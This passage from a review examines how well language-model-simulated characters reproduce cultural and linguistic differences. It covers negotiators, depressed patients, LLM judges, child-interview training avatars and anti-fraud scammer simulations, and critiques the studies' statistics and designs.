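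The persona's effect also depended on the language. With Gemini, headstrong buyers reached more deals than neutral ones in English but fewer in Korean. The neutral buyer in English produced the odd result. When the seller was in no hurry, 32 of 36 such negotiations collapsed, and in 28 of them the buyer walked away, typically after treating its target price as a hard limit. The headstrong buyer may have done better because its instructions allowed it to concede if it would otherwise lose the deal.

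The buyers' first offers were almost the same in both languages. The difference came later, mostly because Korean-speaking sellers conceded more. Eom and Khandwekar put prices on a scale from the buyer's target to the seller's:

z = (price − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target)

Suppose the buyer hopes to pay $100 and the seller hopes to get $200. Gemini's average agreed price would be about $151 in English (0.513 on this scale) and $126 in Korean (0.263). These averages leave out failed negotiations, and the language affected which ones failed, so they don't show that buyers in general do better in Korean.

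The cause of the difference is unclear. A language model translated the listings and persona instructions, and one fluent speaker checked the translations, but "headstrong" may still read as a slightly weaker instruction in Korean. The buyer and seller also always spoke the same language, so the effect could come from either of them. The Korean speakers were still haggling in dollars over goods in the United States.

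### Sensitivity to language and cultural accuracy

Both negotiation studies show that the outcome changes with the language. Neither tests cultural accuracy, which is whether the outcome matches what people from the simulated culture would do. If real Americans reached a deal over these items 75 per cent of the time and real Koreans 55 per cent, Gemini's results would be wrong for both groups and would rank them in the wrong order, even though the model would be just as sensitive to language.

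Sinha, Eom and their co-authors warn against reading their results as evidence about human negotiators. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) is less careful. It found that models cooperated least in Arabic, called this "Linguistic-Cultural Priming" and suggested that it may reflect cultural patterns in the training data. That is possible, but a weaker command of Arabic or a harsher translation could produce the same result. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also found differences in cooperation between languages, but did not attribute them to culture, because the wording of the prompts differed too.

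*LLMs and Cultural Values*, the persuasion study and the study of everyday norms all include the necessary comparison with people from the countries concerned. In all three, the choice of language changed the answers more reliably than it improved them. But none of the studies involved a conversation.

For negotiation, the closest comparison is in English. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 248 pairs of people who role-played a dispute over a sports jersey bought online. The team matched the spread of personalities and priorities in the simulation to that of the human participants, but all the models still differed from people in their wording, anger and tactics. GPT-4.1 came closest on anger, but its disputes still contained about 1.6 times as much as the human ones, according to software that rates anger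 in text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest on tactics but was furthest off on anger.

The human disputes come from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection gathered from people in more than 75 countries. Researchers could use it to test whether models reproduce how arguing differs between countries. But Kwon and colleagues describe its dialogues as English, so a test of Gemini's Korean would still need Koreans haggling in Korean, ideally over the same 12 items.

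### Practising with such a partner

Tools for practising difficult conversations with a simulated counterpart already exist, according to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). If a company offered one in English and Korean with the same characters, its staff could do quite different exercises, and the company could not fairly compare their scores. For example, an employee playing the buyer in Korean might learn to wait because the seller keeps lowering the price. If a supposedly neutral buyer walks out within a few turns in English, a colleague playing the seller might learn to concede early. Models played both sides in these experiments, so a human learner might change the pattern, but nobody has shown that the two versions would be equally hard.

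Some simulated partners would also be too easy to bargain with. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a bargaining-game experiment in which models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people demanded more and were refused more often. Learners who practise only with such a partner would get little experience of being refused.

The simulated partner may not stay in the language it was instructed to use. In the Indian-language games, between 2 and 10 per cent of turns failed an automatic language check, and Qwen conducted 12 of its 216 Korean negotiations entirely in English.

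Manners are harder to judge. Another language model labelled how Gemini's negotiators phrased refusals, counter-offers and other moves that could offend. Sellers were more polite in Korean, softening about 12 per cent of these moves compared with 4 per cent in English. They were still blunt most of the time, and Eom and Khandwekar had no recordings of real Korean sellers, so they could not check whether that is normal.

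## Do simulated patients describe illness as patients in other cultures do?

Simulated patients with depression are easier to compare with real people than simulated Korean sellers are, because for decades clinicians have studied what patients in different countries tell their doctors.

This matters for training because students learn to recognise distress from the way patients describe it. In *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), for example, trainee therapists talk to a simulated patient and try to work out the beliefs behind what the patient says. If every simulated patient starts by talking about hopelessness and guilt, trainees will get good at noticing those feelings. A real patient who reports headaches and poor sleep, and would mention her sadness only if asked, might then receive only painkillers.

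### Headaches in Changsha

The usual claim is that depressed people in East Asia mostly report bodily (somatic) symptoms, such as tiredness, pain and poor sleep, while Westerners mostly report psychological ones, such as sadness and guilt. The best-known evidence is a study published in 1982 by the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, who examined 100 patients at a hospital in Changsha, China. They had neurasthenia, a diagnosis that emphasises exhaustion and bodily complaints. Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013) recount in *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"* that 87 of the patients also met American criteria for some form of depression. Headaches were a chief complaint for 90 per cent, but only 9 per cent reported depressed mood. In a later study, 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese outpatients named a bodily symptom as their main problem, compared with 13 per cent of Australians of European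 descent.

Researchers dispute how general the pattern is. A study of 1,146 patients in 14 countries found a similar balance of bodily and psychological symptoms everywhere. But patients at walk-in clinics, who had no regular doctor, were more likely to present with bodily complaints than patients who saw their usual doctor. Some apparent cultural differences may therefore come from how countries organise their clinics.

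The pattern has also changed over time. In 2002, a team that included some of Dere's co-authors recruited 175 outpatients at the hospital where Kleinman had worked and 107 Canadians of European descent at a clinic in Toronto. In a structured interview, the Chinese patients did report more of the typical bodily symptoms and fewer psychological ones overall. But the team had first asked an open question about why they had come, and the answers were much more alike:

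| Symptom volunteered | Changsha | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 56.0% | 48.6% |
| Fatigue | 21.1% | 28.0% |
| Pain | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Hopelessness | 1.1% | 8.4% |

Of these four differences, only the one in hopelessness was statistically significant. In the structured interview, the Canadians were also more likely to report certain bodily symptoms. About 16 per cent had gained weight, compared with 2 per cent of the Chinese patients, and 18 per cent were sleeping too much, compared with 6 per cent.

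Dere and colleagues conclude that Chinese patients emphasise bodily symptoms without denying sadness, and that it is just as reasonable to ask why Westerners emphasise their thoughts. *The effects of the gender-culture interaction on self-reports of depressive symptoms* compares Egyptians with Canadians and similarly suggests that an unusual Western emphasis on negative thoughts and feelings may largely explain the difference between them.

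All the patients in Changsha and Toronto had already reached a psychiatric clinic in a large city, so a village doctor might hear less about sadness. The Toronto clinic also specialised in depression, while the Changsha clinic treated a wider range of problems. Still, a simulated patient from Changsha who talks only about her headaches and denies feeling sad would probably be a caricature. A more plausible patient would mention both headaches and sadness, and say less about hopelessness.

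### Choosing symptoms from a list

In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the usual pattern. They told each model that it was an American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian person with depression, gave it no other traits, and asked it to pick one, three or five symptoms from a list of five bodily and nine psychological ones. Half of the prompts also told it to think carefully about how people of its cultural background express depression. The team ran each combination 100 times on GPT-4o and four small open models, all now dated.

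The score is a simple difference:

alignment = bodily share for Eastern characters − bodily share for Western characters

A positive score matches the clinical pattern. In English, only three of the 30 combinations of model (five), number of symptoms (three) and type of prompt (two) had a positive score. GPT-4o had the highest, 0.35 (0.73 − 0.38), when it had to choose a single symptom and received the cultural reminder. When it could choose three symptoms and received the same reminder, its score was −0.02 (0.32 − 0.34).

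The main reason seems to be that the models tended to choose the same symptoms for everyone. In English, they chose fatigue in 62 per cent of runs, depressed mood in 59 per cent and loss of interest in 39 per cent, averaged over all countries and settings. They almost never chose suicidal thoughts, possibly because developers train models to avoid the subject. Unless a case writer adds such thoughts to the profile, a student might never practise responding to them.

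The team then prompted the Eastern characters in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi, and native speakers checked the prompts. Alignment improved in 15 of the 30 settings but did not change significantly overall. The small DeepSeek model improved in all six of its settings, while GPT-4o got worse in all six. Going by the published averages, the score was now positive in 15 of the 30 settings, up from three.

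The Western characters were still prompted in English, so even this improvement may reflect the prompt's language rather than knowledge of Japan, China or India. A model might pick more bodily symptoms for any character when prompted in Hindi. Prompting an American character in Hindi would show whether this happens.

The team also reversed the task, giving the models a symptom and asking which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. With English prompts, the answers fitted the clinical pattern in 4 of 40 settings. In 31, the model favoured the same nationality for both kinds of symptom. With prompts in the Eastern languages, the models usually attributed all kinds of symptoms to the Eastern group.

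Sakai and colleagues suspect that the web text used to train language models contains little about how people in different cultures talk about mental illness. English text may also describe Eastern patients from a Western point of view. They add that their symptom list comes from the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, and that the East–West difference may depend on how a clinician asks.

The pattern they test for is rather crude. The comparison for India concerns which symptoms psychiatrists consider important, and the one for Japan involves college students, not patients. The list has only one item for changes in weight and appetite, so it can't show the Canadians' tendency to gain weight. A model that gives Chinese and Canadian patients equal amounts of fatigue and depressed mood would score zero for those symptoms, even though its output would be close to what patients in Changsha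 and Toronto volunteered.

Some of the answers are wrong by either standard, though. In English, Llama 3.1 8B chose worthlessness and guilt more often for Eastern characters in every setting, but the patients in Changsha reported less of these feelings than those in Toronto.

### The same twelve patients in four languages

Picking symptoms from a list is also very different from talking to a therapist. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) generated whole conversations with 12 depressed characters. The characters' profiles come from *TalkDep* (Wang, Perez and colleagues, 2025), and three clinical psychologists designed the template. Two other psychologists then talked to the characters and rated them 3.92 out of 5 on average for qualities such as naturalness and realistic symptoms.

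Each profile has a score on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a questionnaire that rates 21 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 63:

| Level of depression | Scores of the three characters |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 5, 6, 7 |
| Mild | 12, 13, 15 |
| Moderate | 22, 23, 28 |
| Severe | 35, 38, 40 |

Xu and Abdullah added two fields, nationality and language, to make American, Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions of their simulated patients that speak English, Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi. They left the rest of each profile unchanged and in English. One of the severely depressed characters is a 41-year-old woman who has lived alone since her divorce and reads posts in an online support group. Her profile includes sample replies such as "Honestly? Not great." The Bangladeshi version has the same life and the same English sample replies, plus an instruction to speak Bengali.

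GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now outdated, played the therapist. Each character had five short conversations, one about each of four symptoms and one about all four, for a total of 60 per language. The published prompt for the therapist model contains the patient's profile and an instruction to write example conversations, so GPT-4o-mini may have written both sides.

Five models then acted as judges. A judge read the conversations of two characters, without seeing their profiles, and decided which of them was more depressed or declared a tie. Twelve characters make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs per language. The table shows how often the judges were right, leaving out ties, and guessing would give about 50 per cent:

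| Judge | English | Bengali | Hindi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 91% | 83% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 63% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 45% | 65% | 76% |

Every judge did best in English. Some mistakes are much worse than others. In 12 of the 66 pairs, both characters are at the same level of depression, and few clinicians would mind if a judge confused a score of 5 with a score of 6. But mistaking a severely depressed patient for a mildly depressed one could be dangerous.

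GPT-4o-mini rarely made the serious mistake of crossing a severity level. It did so once each in English, Bengali and Hindi, and three times in Mandarin. Its lower accuracy in Hindi than in English therefore came entirely from errors on pairs at the same level.

Llama was much worse. About 40 per cent of its errors crossed a level in English and 77 per cent in Bengali. Guessing would give about 82 per cent, because 54 of the 66 pairs cross a level, so Llama did little better than guessing in Bengali. DeepSeek-R1-8B, another small model, called a tie between two patients whose scores were 34 points apart, out of a possible 35.

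The smaller differences between languages may be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison in English, Llama 3.1 8B was right 76 per cent of the time, 8 points less than in the newer study. That difference is almost as large as GPT-4o-mini's 9-point gap between English and Mandarin. Each character appears in 11 pairs, so one unclear patient can cause several errors. Xu and Abdullah did not test the differences for statistical significance. The small models' drop in Bengali and Hindi is probably too large to be due to chance, but the stronger models' results are less conclusive.

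### A badly written patient or a bad judge?

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language is not enough to create a usable patient. They acknowledge that the conversations may have lost the signs of severity or the judges may have been bad at reading them, and that their design can't fully separate these explanations.

However, all the judges read the same conversations, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the Bengali patients correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The Bengali conversations must therefore have kept the signs of severity, and most of Llama's failure in Bengali must come from how it judged them. GPT-4o-mini might have an advantage because it helped to write the conversations, but DeepSeek-V3.2, which comes from a different company, did nearly as well.

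The Mandarin results, however, are weak evidence that the conversations themselves were less clear than the English ones. Both of the stronger judges lost about 9 points compared with English, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese company and its model presumably reads Mandarin well.

A cleaner way to test a model as a judge is to give it the same content in several languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models this way in 25 languages, across five tasks such as answering questions and summarising. The models judged reference answers, so their verdicts should have been favourable in every language. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was particularly poor in languages with little training text, such as Telugu.

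This looks worse than it is, because kappa can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 98 per cent of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. Since the content didn't change, the disagreements came from the judges or from small differences in translation, not from a badly written patient.

An LLM judge can also be less reliable in one language than its overall score suggests. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which a model's grades correlated with experts' grades at 0.948. That figure combines two languages, so it doesn't show whether the model graded equally well in both.

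Clinicians who speak the language could settle much of this. For example, psychiatrists in Dhaka could read the Bengali conversations without knowing the scores. If they ranked the patients correctly where Llama failed, the problem would be Llama's judging, and if they failed too, the problem would be the conversations. Several psychiatrists would have to read each conversation, because clinicians also disagree.

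They could also say whether anyone in Dhaka talks like these patients, which the ranking test doesn't measure. A word-for-word Bengali translation of the American woman's replies could preserve her level of depression, and the judges would then rank her correctly even if no one in Dhaka talks that way.

Depression scores may not be comparable across cultures either. *Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale (CES-D)*, which compares elderly Chinese and Dutch people, warns that people in Eastern countries may under- or over-report some symptoms on questionnaires validated mainly in the West. A Bangladeshi patient with a BDI-II score of 35 might not resemble an American with the same score.

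### When the same model plays the patient and grades the student

Suppose a trainee counsellor in Dhaka talks to a simulated patient in Bengali and then has to say how severe the depression is. A model compares her answer with the patient's profile and grades her questions. If the patient is badly written, a severe case may sound mild, and the trainee loses marks for calling it mild even though that is how it sounded. If the patient is well written but the grading model handles Bengali badly, she may lose marks for a tactful question that the model did not recognise as one. Her low score alone doesn't show whether the school needs to rewrite the patient or replace the grading model.

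Using the same model to write the patient and grade the students can hide the problem. Suppose the model learned how depressed Bangladeshis talk mostly from English text. It will write a patient who uses translated English phrases, and it may give high marks to students who respond to those phrases. Scores could then rise without any sign that the patient was unrealistic. PersonaFactory carried a similar risk because a language model checked other models' profiles for stereotypes.

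Even in English, a model's ratings can be a poor substitute for people's. *PatientAct* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) simulates therapy clients who reveal painful memories only after the therapist has earned their trust. GPT-5.4 and people with a background in psychology each rated the conversations on five qualities, including realism and how naturally the client resisted the therapist. The correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones ranged from 0.09 to 0.37 across the five qualities, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

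The team also removed the step that determines the client's emotional reaction and behaviour before each reply. The human raters scored the simplified clients lower on all five qualities, but GPT-5.4 scored them higher on all five. GPT-4o played the clients, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may favour the usual style of its own model family.

### Realism in one language

Human raters gave PatientAct's simulated clients 4.15 out of 5 for realism, compared with 3.52 for PATIENT-Ψ, the best of the three older systems in the comparison. But every conversation was in English, and the tests covered only depression and anxiety. Sabour and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other cultures and languages, and that the model-written profiles may under-represent how mental illness appears outside the West. They varied the clients' demographic backgrounds, but say this doesn't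 address deeper differences in how people experience and express distress.

Some design choices would need to be reconsidered for another culture. For instance, PatientAct's profiles list factors that made a client vulnerable, such as a family that discourages showing emotion. Where most families expect restraint, this would hardly explain why one person became depressed and the neighbours did not.

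The trust mechanism might adapt better. It lets the simulated patient disclose everyday symptoms early and painful memories only later, so it could also represent a patient who tells an unfamiliar doctor about her headaches and mentions her sadness on a later visit. Local clinicians would have to decide what the patient discloses first, because more than half of the patients in Changsha volunteered their depressed mood straight away.

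Sabour and colleagues did not test whether more realistic clients produce better counsellors. The evidence for training with *PATIENT-Ψ* is also limited, because it consists of trainees' own reports of how much they had improved after two sessions.

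## Has simulation training worked when moved from one country to another?

Trainees can feel that they have improved when they have not, so better evidence has to come from what they do after training. It also matters whom they do it with. Suppose the nursing school in Oaxaca adopts a simulator from Boston and reports that the training worked. This could mean any of three things:

- The students got better at talking to the simulated patients.
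- They got better with real patients in Oaxaca, after practising on characters adapted to Oaxaca.
- They got better with real patients in Oaxaca, although the characters still represented people in Boston.

Researchers have found in several countries that trainees improve inside a simulation, which is the easiest kind of improvement to measure. They have found improvement with real people less often, and there is hardly any evidence on whether it still occurs when the simulated characters and the real people come from different cultures.

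### A simulated child with fixed odds

The best example is a training programme for people who interview children about suspected sexual abuse. The child's statement is often the only evidence, and young children are easy to mislead. *A Mega-Analysis of the Effects of Feedback* (Pompedda, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which a clown visited children at daycare. When an adult later suggested that the clown had told them to keep a secret, 20 per cent of the children wrongly agreed. Guidelines therefore recommend open questions, such as "Tell me what happened", but many interviewers who know this still ask yes-or-no questions or questions that suggest an answer.

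The programme, Avatar Training, has 16 computer-generated children aged four or six. In their scripts, half have been abused and half have not. The trainee reads about the case and then questions the child aloud for up to ten minutes. A human operator classifies each question by type, and the software plays a video clip of the child's answer. The answers come from a script and a set of probabilities, which the developers based on research into children's memory and suggestibility, rather than from a language model.

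Haginoya, Yamamoto and colleagues (2020) give some of these probabilities in *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback*. Each simulated child's script contains nine details about the case. A recommended question has a 12.5 per cent chance of drawing out the next detail from a four-year-old, and a 25 per cent chance with a six-year-old. Other questions never produce these details, but they can produce false ones. For example, a simulated four-year-old who has not been abused answers yes to "Did dad hurt you?" 30 per cent of the time.

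The nine details come in a fixed order, and the last four contain what the trainee needs to work out what happened. Drawing out all nine would take an average of 36 recommended questions with a six-year-old (9 / 0.25) and 72 with a four-year-old (9 / 0.125).

After each simulated interview, trainees who receive feedback learn what really happened to the child. They also get comments on four of their questions, two good and two bad. After a real interview, trainers can rarely tell trainees what happened, because nobody may ever find out whether the child's account was right.

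### The programme in Japan and China

Earlier trials took place in Finland and Italy. For Japan, Haginoya and colleagues changed the scripts only slightly. For example, they moved one suspected incident from a church to a local children's group. Japanese police investigators then checked that the cases were realistic. The team randomly assigned 32 students to conduct six interviews online, 17 with feedback and 15 without. The table shows the share of their questions that were of a recommended type:

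| Group | First interview | Sixth interview |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 45% | 65% |
| No feedback | 43% | 42% |

At the sixth interview, the groups differed by 0.91 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but with so few students the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.6. Seven of the 17 students with feedback improved by more than random variation would explain, and none of the other 15 did. (A later review by Leiva, Pereda and Cenzano (2025), *Extended reality (XR) in psychosocial and forensic interventions*, puts the rise at 31.4 to 56.3 per cent, which does not match the trial's own figures.)

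The students improved mainly by asking fewer bad questions and did not ask significantly more good ones. Feedback also didn't help them find out what had happened, and only 5 per cent of all their explanations were fully correct. The odds built into the software probably explain much of this. The students asked an average of only 16.6 questions per interview, good and bad together, so few of them can have reached the last details.

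Participants in earlier research asked around 20 to 40 questions. Haginoya and colleagues suggest that Japanese students may ask fewer because they feel more shame about mistakes. This is possible, but the team had also moved the training online, where trainees and trainers could only hear each other, so the trial can't show whether the country or the medium made the difference.

In China, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 81 students to four groups for *Effects of combining feedback and hypothesis-testing*, and each student conducted five interviews. One group received feedback, another had to write down possible explanations of the case before each interview, including innocent ones, a third did both, and a control group did neither. From the third interview onwards, both groups with feedback asked a higher share of recommended questions and obtained a higher share of correct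 details than the other two. Students who wrote down explanations without feedback asked more bad questions over time. They may have been trying to confirm or rule out each explanation, and yes-or-no questions seem suited to that. As in Japan, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they worked out what had happened.

The mega-analysis by Pompedda and colleagues, which predates the Chinese trial, combines the raw data of nine studies with 394 participants, about 40 per cent of them Japanese. The share of recommended questions rose by 5.3 percentage points more per interview with feedback than without it. The Japanese students in the table come fairly close to this, as their advantage over the control group grew by 21 points over five further interviews, or 4.2 points per interview.

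More practice also helped. Among participants who received feedback, 23 per cent of those who did four interviews reliably increased the number of recommended questions they asked, compared with 80 per cent of those who did eight. By the eighth interview, half of the conclusions were correct.

The analysis tests whether professional experience and parenthood affect learning, and people with either tended to improve faster. It does not test whether country affects learning. The team could use its existing data to compare Japanese and European participants, although differences in occupation and medium would complicate the comparison.

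### From simulated children to real ones

All these results come from simulated interviews, but *Transfer of Simulated Interview Training Effects into Interviews with Children* (Pompedda, Palu and colleagues, 2020) also tested trainees with real children. The researchers trained 40 psychologists in Italy and 69 psychology students in Estonia, and gave half of them feedback. A week later, each trainee interviewed two children who had taken part in a staged event, such as a pirate game. The researchers had filmed the events, so they could check what the children said.

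In both countries, trainees who had received feedback asked the children a higher share of recommended questions than the control group did. This is good evidence that the habit carried over to real children. But what the trainees found out did not clearly improve. Here are the averages for all interviews, including those in which the child never mentioned the event:

| | Italy, feedback | Italy, control | Estonia, feedback | Estonia, control |
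|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details that were correct | 14% | 14% | 49% | 65% |
| Correct conclusions | 15% | 19% | 26% | 28% |

The team does report more accurate details in Italy, but only among the 35 interviews in which the child gave at least one detail about the event. These were 23 of the control group's 36 interviews and 12 of the feedback group's 40. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the children interviewed by psychologists in the feedback group, whose open questions may have led fewer children to talk at all. The event in Italy included a secret, which the researchers dropped in Estonia because it had kept children from talking. In Estonia, nearly all the children in both groups said something about the event.

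In Estonia, the trainees who received feedback obtained more correct details but also more incorrect ones, and the share of correct details fell. The simulation could not have prepared them for this, because a simulated child never gives a false detail in response to an open question, whereas a real child who is talking freely can mix true and false details in one sentence.

The only test in real investigations also comes from Estonia. Kask, Pompedda and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children*, recruited 22 police investigators, 17 of whom supplied transcripts of interviews with children in actual abuse cases. The share of recommended questions rose from 48 per cent before training with feedback to 59 per cent afterwards, and suggestive questions fell from 6.2 to 1.8 per interview. Children were no less likely to report abuse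 for the first time, which is reassuring after the Italian result, though the sample was small.

The design is weaker than that of the experiments with staged events. The team had planned to compare officers who received feedback with officers who did not, but too few took part, so it compared all the interviews from before the training with all those from after it. The officers also chose which transcripts to hand over, and the training might have made them better at picking good ones. The p-value of 0.022 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.044, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

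Other accounts overstate the improvement. A rise from 48 to 59 per cent is 11 percentage points, or 23 per cent in relative terms. Kask, Baugerud and Volbert (2024) put it at 29 per cent in their editorial *Technological solutions helping to train specialists' interviewing skills*, and Leiva and colleagues put it at 58 per cent.

Some evidence from Italy and Estonia suggests that learners improve with real people in their own country, but the Japanese and Chinese trials included no real children. The Estonian training may be a weak test of crossing cultures, because its cases were close copies of those used in other countries, with a few changes to things like games and religious settings. Estonian officers did better with Estonian children after practising on these cases. But nobody compared the cases with ones written from scratch in Estonia, so we can't tell whether the borrowed material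 made the training less effective.

### Why open questions might travel well

Asking open questions is a skill that may well work in many places. "Tell me what happened" makes a child recall an event, while a yes-or-no question only requires her to recognise something an adult has mentioned, and young children tend to say yes even when they don't know. This has more to do with memory and age than with local manners. Trainers in Japan have also taught open questioning since 2007, using an interview protocol from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, and more than 2,500 people had taken these courses by 2014.

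A nurse needs more local knowledge to judge whether a patient's headaches are a sign of depression, or to decide whether to ask the patient or her daughter. Practising with simulated patients from another country could teach the nurse the wrong answers.

If this explanation is right, the share of open questions should rise by similar amounts in every country. Countries should differ more in behavior that depends on manners, such as how many questions people ask or how they put a child at ease. The Japanese trial fits this prediction quite well, because the share of good questions rose almost as fast as in the pooled data while the number of questions stayed low.

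However, the low number may have been due to the online format. In the Estonian experiment, feedback also did not help students reach more correct conclusions, even inside the simulation, so that failure is not specific to Japan.

The similar gains are also somewhat circular, because the programme teaches trainees to sort questions into types and then scores them by the same types. Japanese students' improvement shows that they can learn the scheme, but not that it works with Japanese children. The developers programmed the simulated children in Japan to reward open questions, as they did in Italy. Haginoya and colleagues cite research supporting open questions in Asia, so the assumption that they work in Japan is reasonable. But if six-year-olds in some country have learned to answer adults briefly, they may respond to "Tell me everything" with silence more often than the simulated children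 do, and trainees there would need to practise what to do next.

A stronger test would teach the same people both to ask open questions and to make supportive statements to the child, as researchers have already done with Japanese participants. What counts as supportive probably varies more between countries than what counts as an open question. The explanation would be much more plausible if the same training in Japan and Italy improved participants' questioning of real children equally but their support unequally.

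The skill also seems to last for at least four months. *Experience and Long-Term Training Effects in Simulated Child Sexual Abuse Interviews* found no substantial decline over that period, though again only with simulated children.

### Replacing the operator with a language model

Avatar Training is expensive to run because it needs a human operator, so several teams have tried to automate it. *AI avatar tells you what happened* presents the first training study with AI-operated child avatars. Software classified the questions of 42 Japanese professionals and selected the avatar's answers. The editorial by Kask and colleagues reports that the software agreed with human operators 72 per cent of the time on whether a question was of a recommended type. In the Estonian police study, two people agreed on 85 per cent of these judgements. With 72 per cent agreement, a trainee who asks a good question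 will quite often get the answer meant for a bad one.

Other teams let a language model produce the child's answers. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* mentions two that gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further training for this purpose. In a Norwegian experiment that the editorial also describes, 30 students questioned a chatbot trained on mock interviews. Students who received automatic feedback improved more at asking open questions than the others did. *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* puts the simulated child in virtual reality. It examines how professionals question the avatar and what they think of it, but not whether they improve.

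This change affects how developers can adapt a simulator to another country. In the older software, the child's suggestibility is a number that anyone can look up. If research showed that four-year-olds in another country gave a false yes 15 per cent of the time instead of 30, a developer could change that number. A language model has no such setting, and its child may be more or less suggestible depending on the language or the wording of the prompt. The developer would have to measure the child's suggestibility again in each country.

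### Fraudsters made in China

Language models already play the fraudster in anti-fraud training, where local knowledge matters a lot. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *ImmuniFraug* for Chinese students. In it, Doubao, a Chinese AI platform, plays a fraudster who speaks or writes to the student, applies pressure and then explains the tricks it used. The ten types of fraud come from a list by China's Ministry of Public Security and include fake police officers, fake loan officers and online romances.

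The team randomly assigned students to either one of these conversations or official reading material about the same type of fraud, and 846 finished. The simulation group did slightly better on a test of eight multiple-choice questions, with a reported effect of 0.151 standard deviations (p = 0.026). This figure may be too high, because the published average scores (35.06 and 34.73) and their spreads imply an effect of only about 0.06. The students may have had little left to learn, as 92 per cent had already had anti-fraud education. The test also did not measure whether they would hang up on a real fraudster.

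*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated scam conversations with 144 people aged 50 or over at a community centre in China. All participants first read about typical signs of fraud. Some then chatted with GPT-4o playing a scammer, some tried to talk a simulated victim out of falling for a scam, and some read a finished conversation. A control group did nothing more. In a test immediately afterwards, those who had chatted with the scammer or the victim recognised the signs of fraud better than the control group. Those who had only read a conversation did not do significantly better than the control group.

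About a month later, among the 84 people who returned and had usable results, there were no significant differences between groups. Scores had not dropped noticeably, so the smaller sample may be the reason. Every test case was a scam, so the test could not show whether people had also become suspicious of honest messages.

The chats with the scammer were often short. Only 35 per cent of them contained all three signs of fraud that the model was supposed to show, compared with 90 per cent of the chats with the victim. Most of the shorter ones ended because the participant showed no interest or left. Those are the right responses to a scammer, but they make the chat less useful for teaching the signs of fraud.

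In both tools, the local content came from people rather than the model. Deng and colleagues collected 103 fraud cases from Chinese news reports, banks and authorities, and left out cases from other countries because fraud may vary between cultures. A police officer checked the signs they extracted, and they instructed GPT-4o, an American model, to use only those signs. This is a sensible way to build a local tool, and the results suggest that such tools can teach something, at least in the short term.

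They don't show how well the tools would work abroad. Some signs of a scam, such as a promise of high returns at low risk, would probably be useful anywhere. Others, such as an invented government investment scheme, depend on which institutions people trust and how those institutions normally contact them. A Mexican pensioner who had practised only on the Chinese versions might recognise the first trick and miss the second. Testing her on Mexican scams of both kinds would show how much of the training carries over.

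### A trial that could settle the question

The trials above compare feedback with no feedback, or a simulation with reading, and none compares characters from two cultures. Leiva and colleagues found that only two of the seven studies of interviewer training in their review tested trainees with real children. They also noted a lack of culturally diverse studies.

A decisive trial would randomly assign learners in one country to profiles from the country where the training was developed or to profiles from their own. For example, half of the nursing students in Oaxaca could practise on simulated patients from Boston and half on patients written with local clinicians. Both groups would use the same language model and receive the same amount of practice and feedback. Both would also practise in Spanish, because if the Boston patients spoke English, the trial would mostly measure the students'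 English. A third group with ordinary teaching would show whether either version was worth using.

All the students would then see real patients in Oaxaca, and assessors who did not know each student's group would score the conversations. The researchers should choose at least two outcomes in advance. One would be a skill that should transfer between countries, such as the share of open questions. The other would depend on local knowledge, such as noticing a problem that patients there rarely mention unless asked. If the Boston group did as well on open questions but missed more of these problems, schools could share simulators for some skills but would need local patients for others.

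Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of those above. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

learners in each group. For a difference as large as the one in the Japanese trial (0.91), that is 19. But that trial compared feedback with none, and two decent versions of the same simulator would presumably differ by less. For a difference of 0.3, each group needs about 175 students, more than most nursing schools could supply in a year.

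A small trial that found no difference would also not show that the Boston patients were good enough. To show that, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how much worse a result they could accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything worse.

Measuring the second outcome is harder still. Pompedda, Palu and their co-authors could check what children said because they had staged the event, but researchers can't stage an illness. The students would have to see patients whose histories an experienced local clinician had already taken, so that the assessors knew what there was to find.

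## What do learners pick up from a character that misrepresents a culture?

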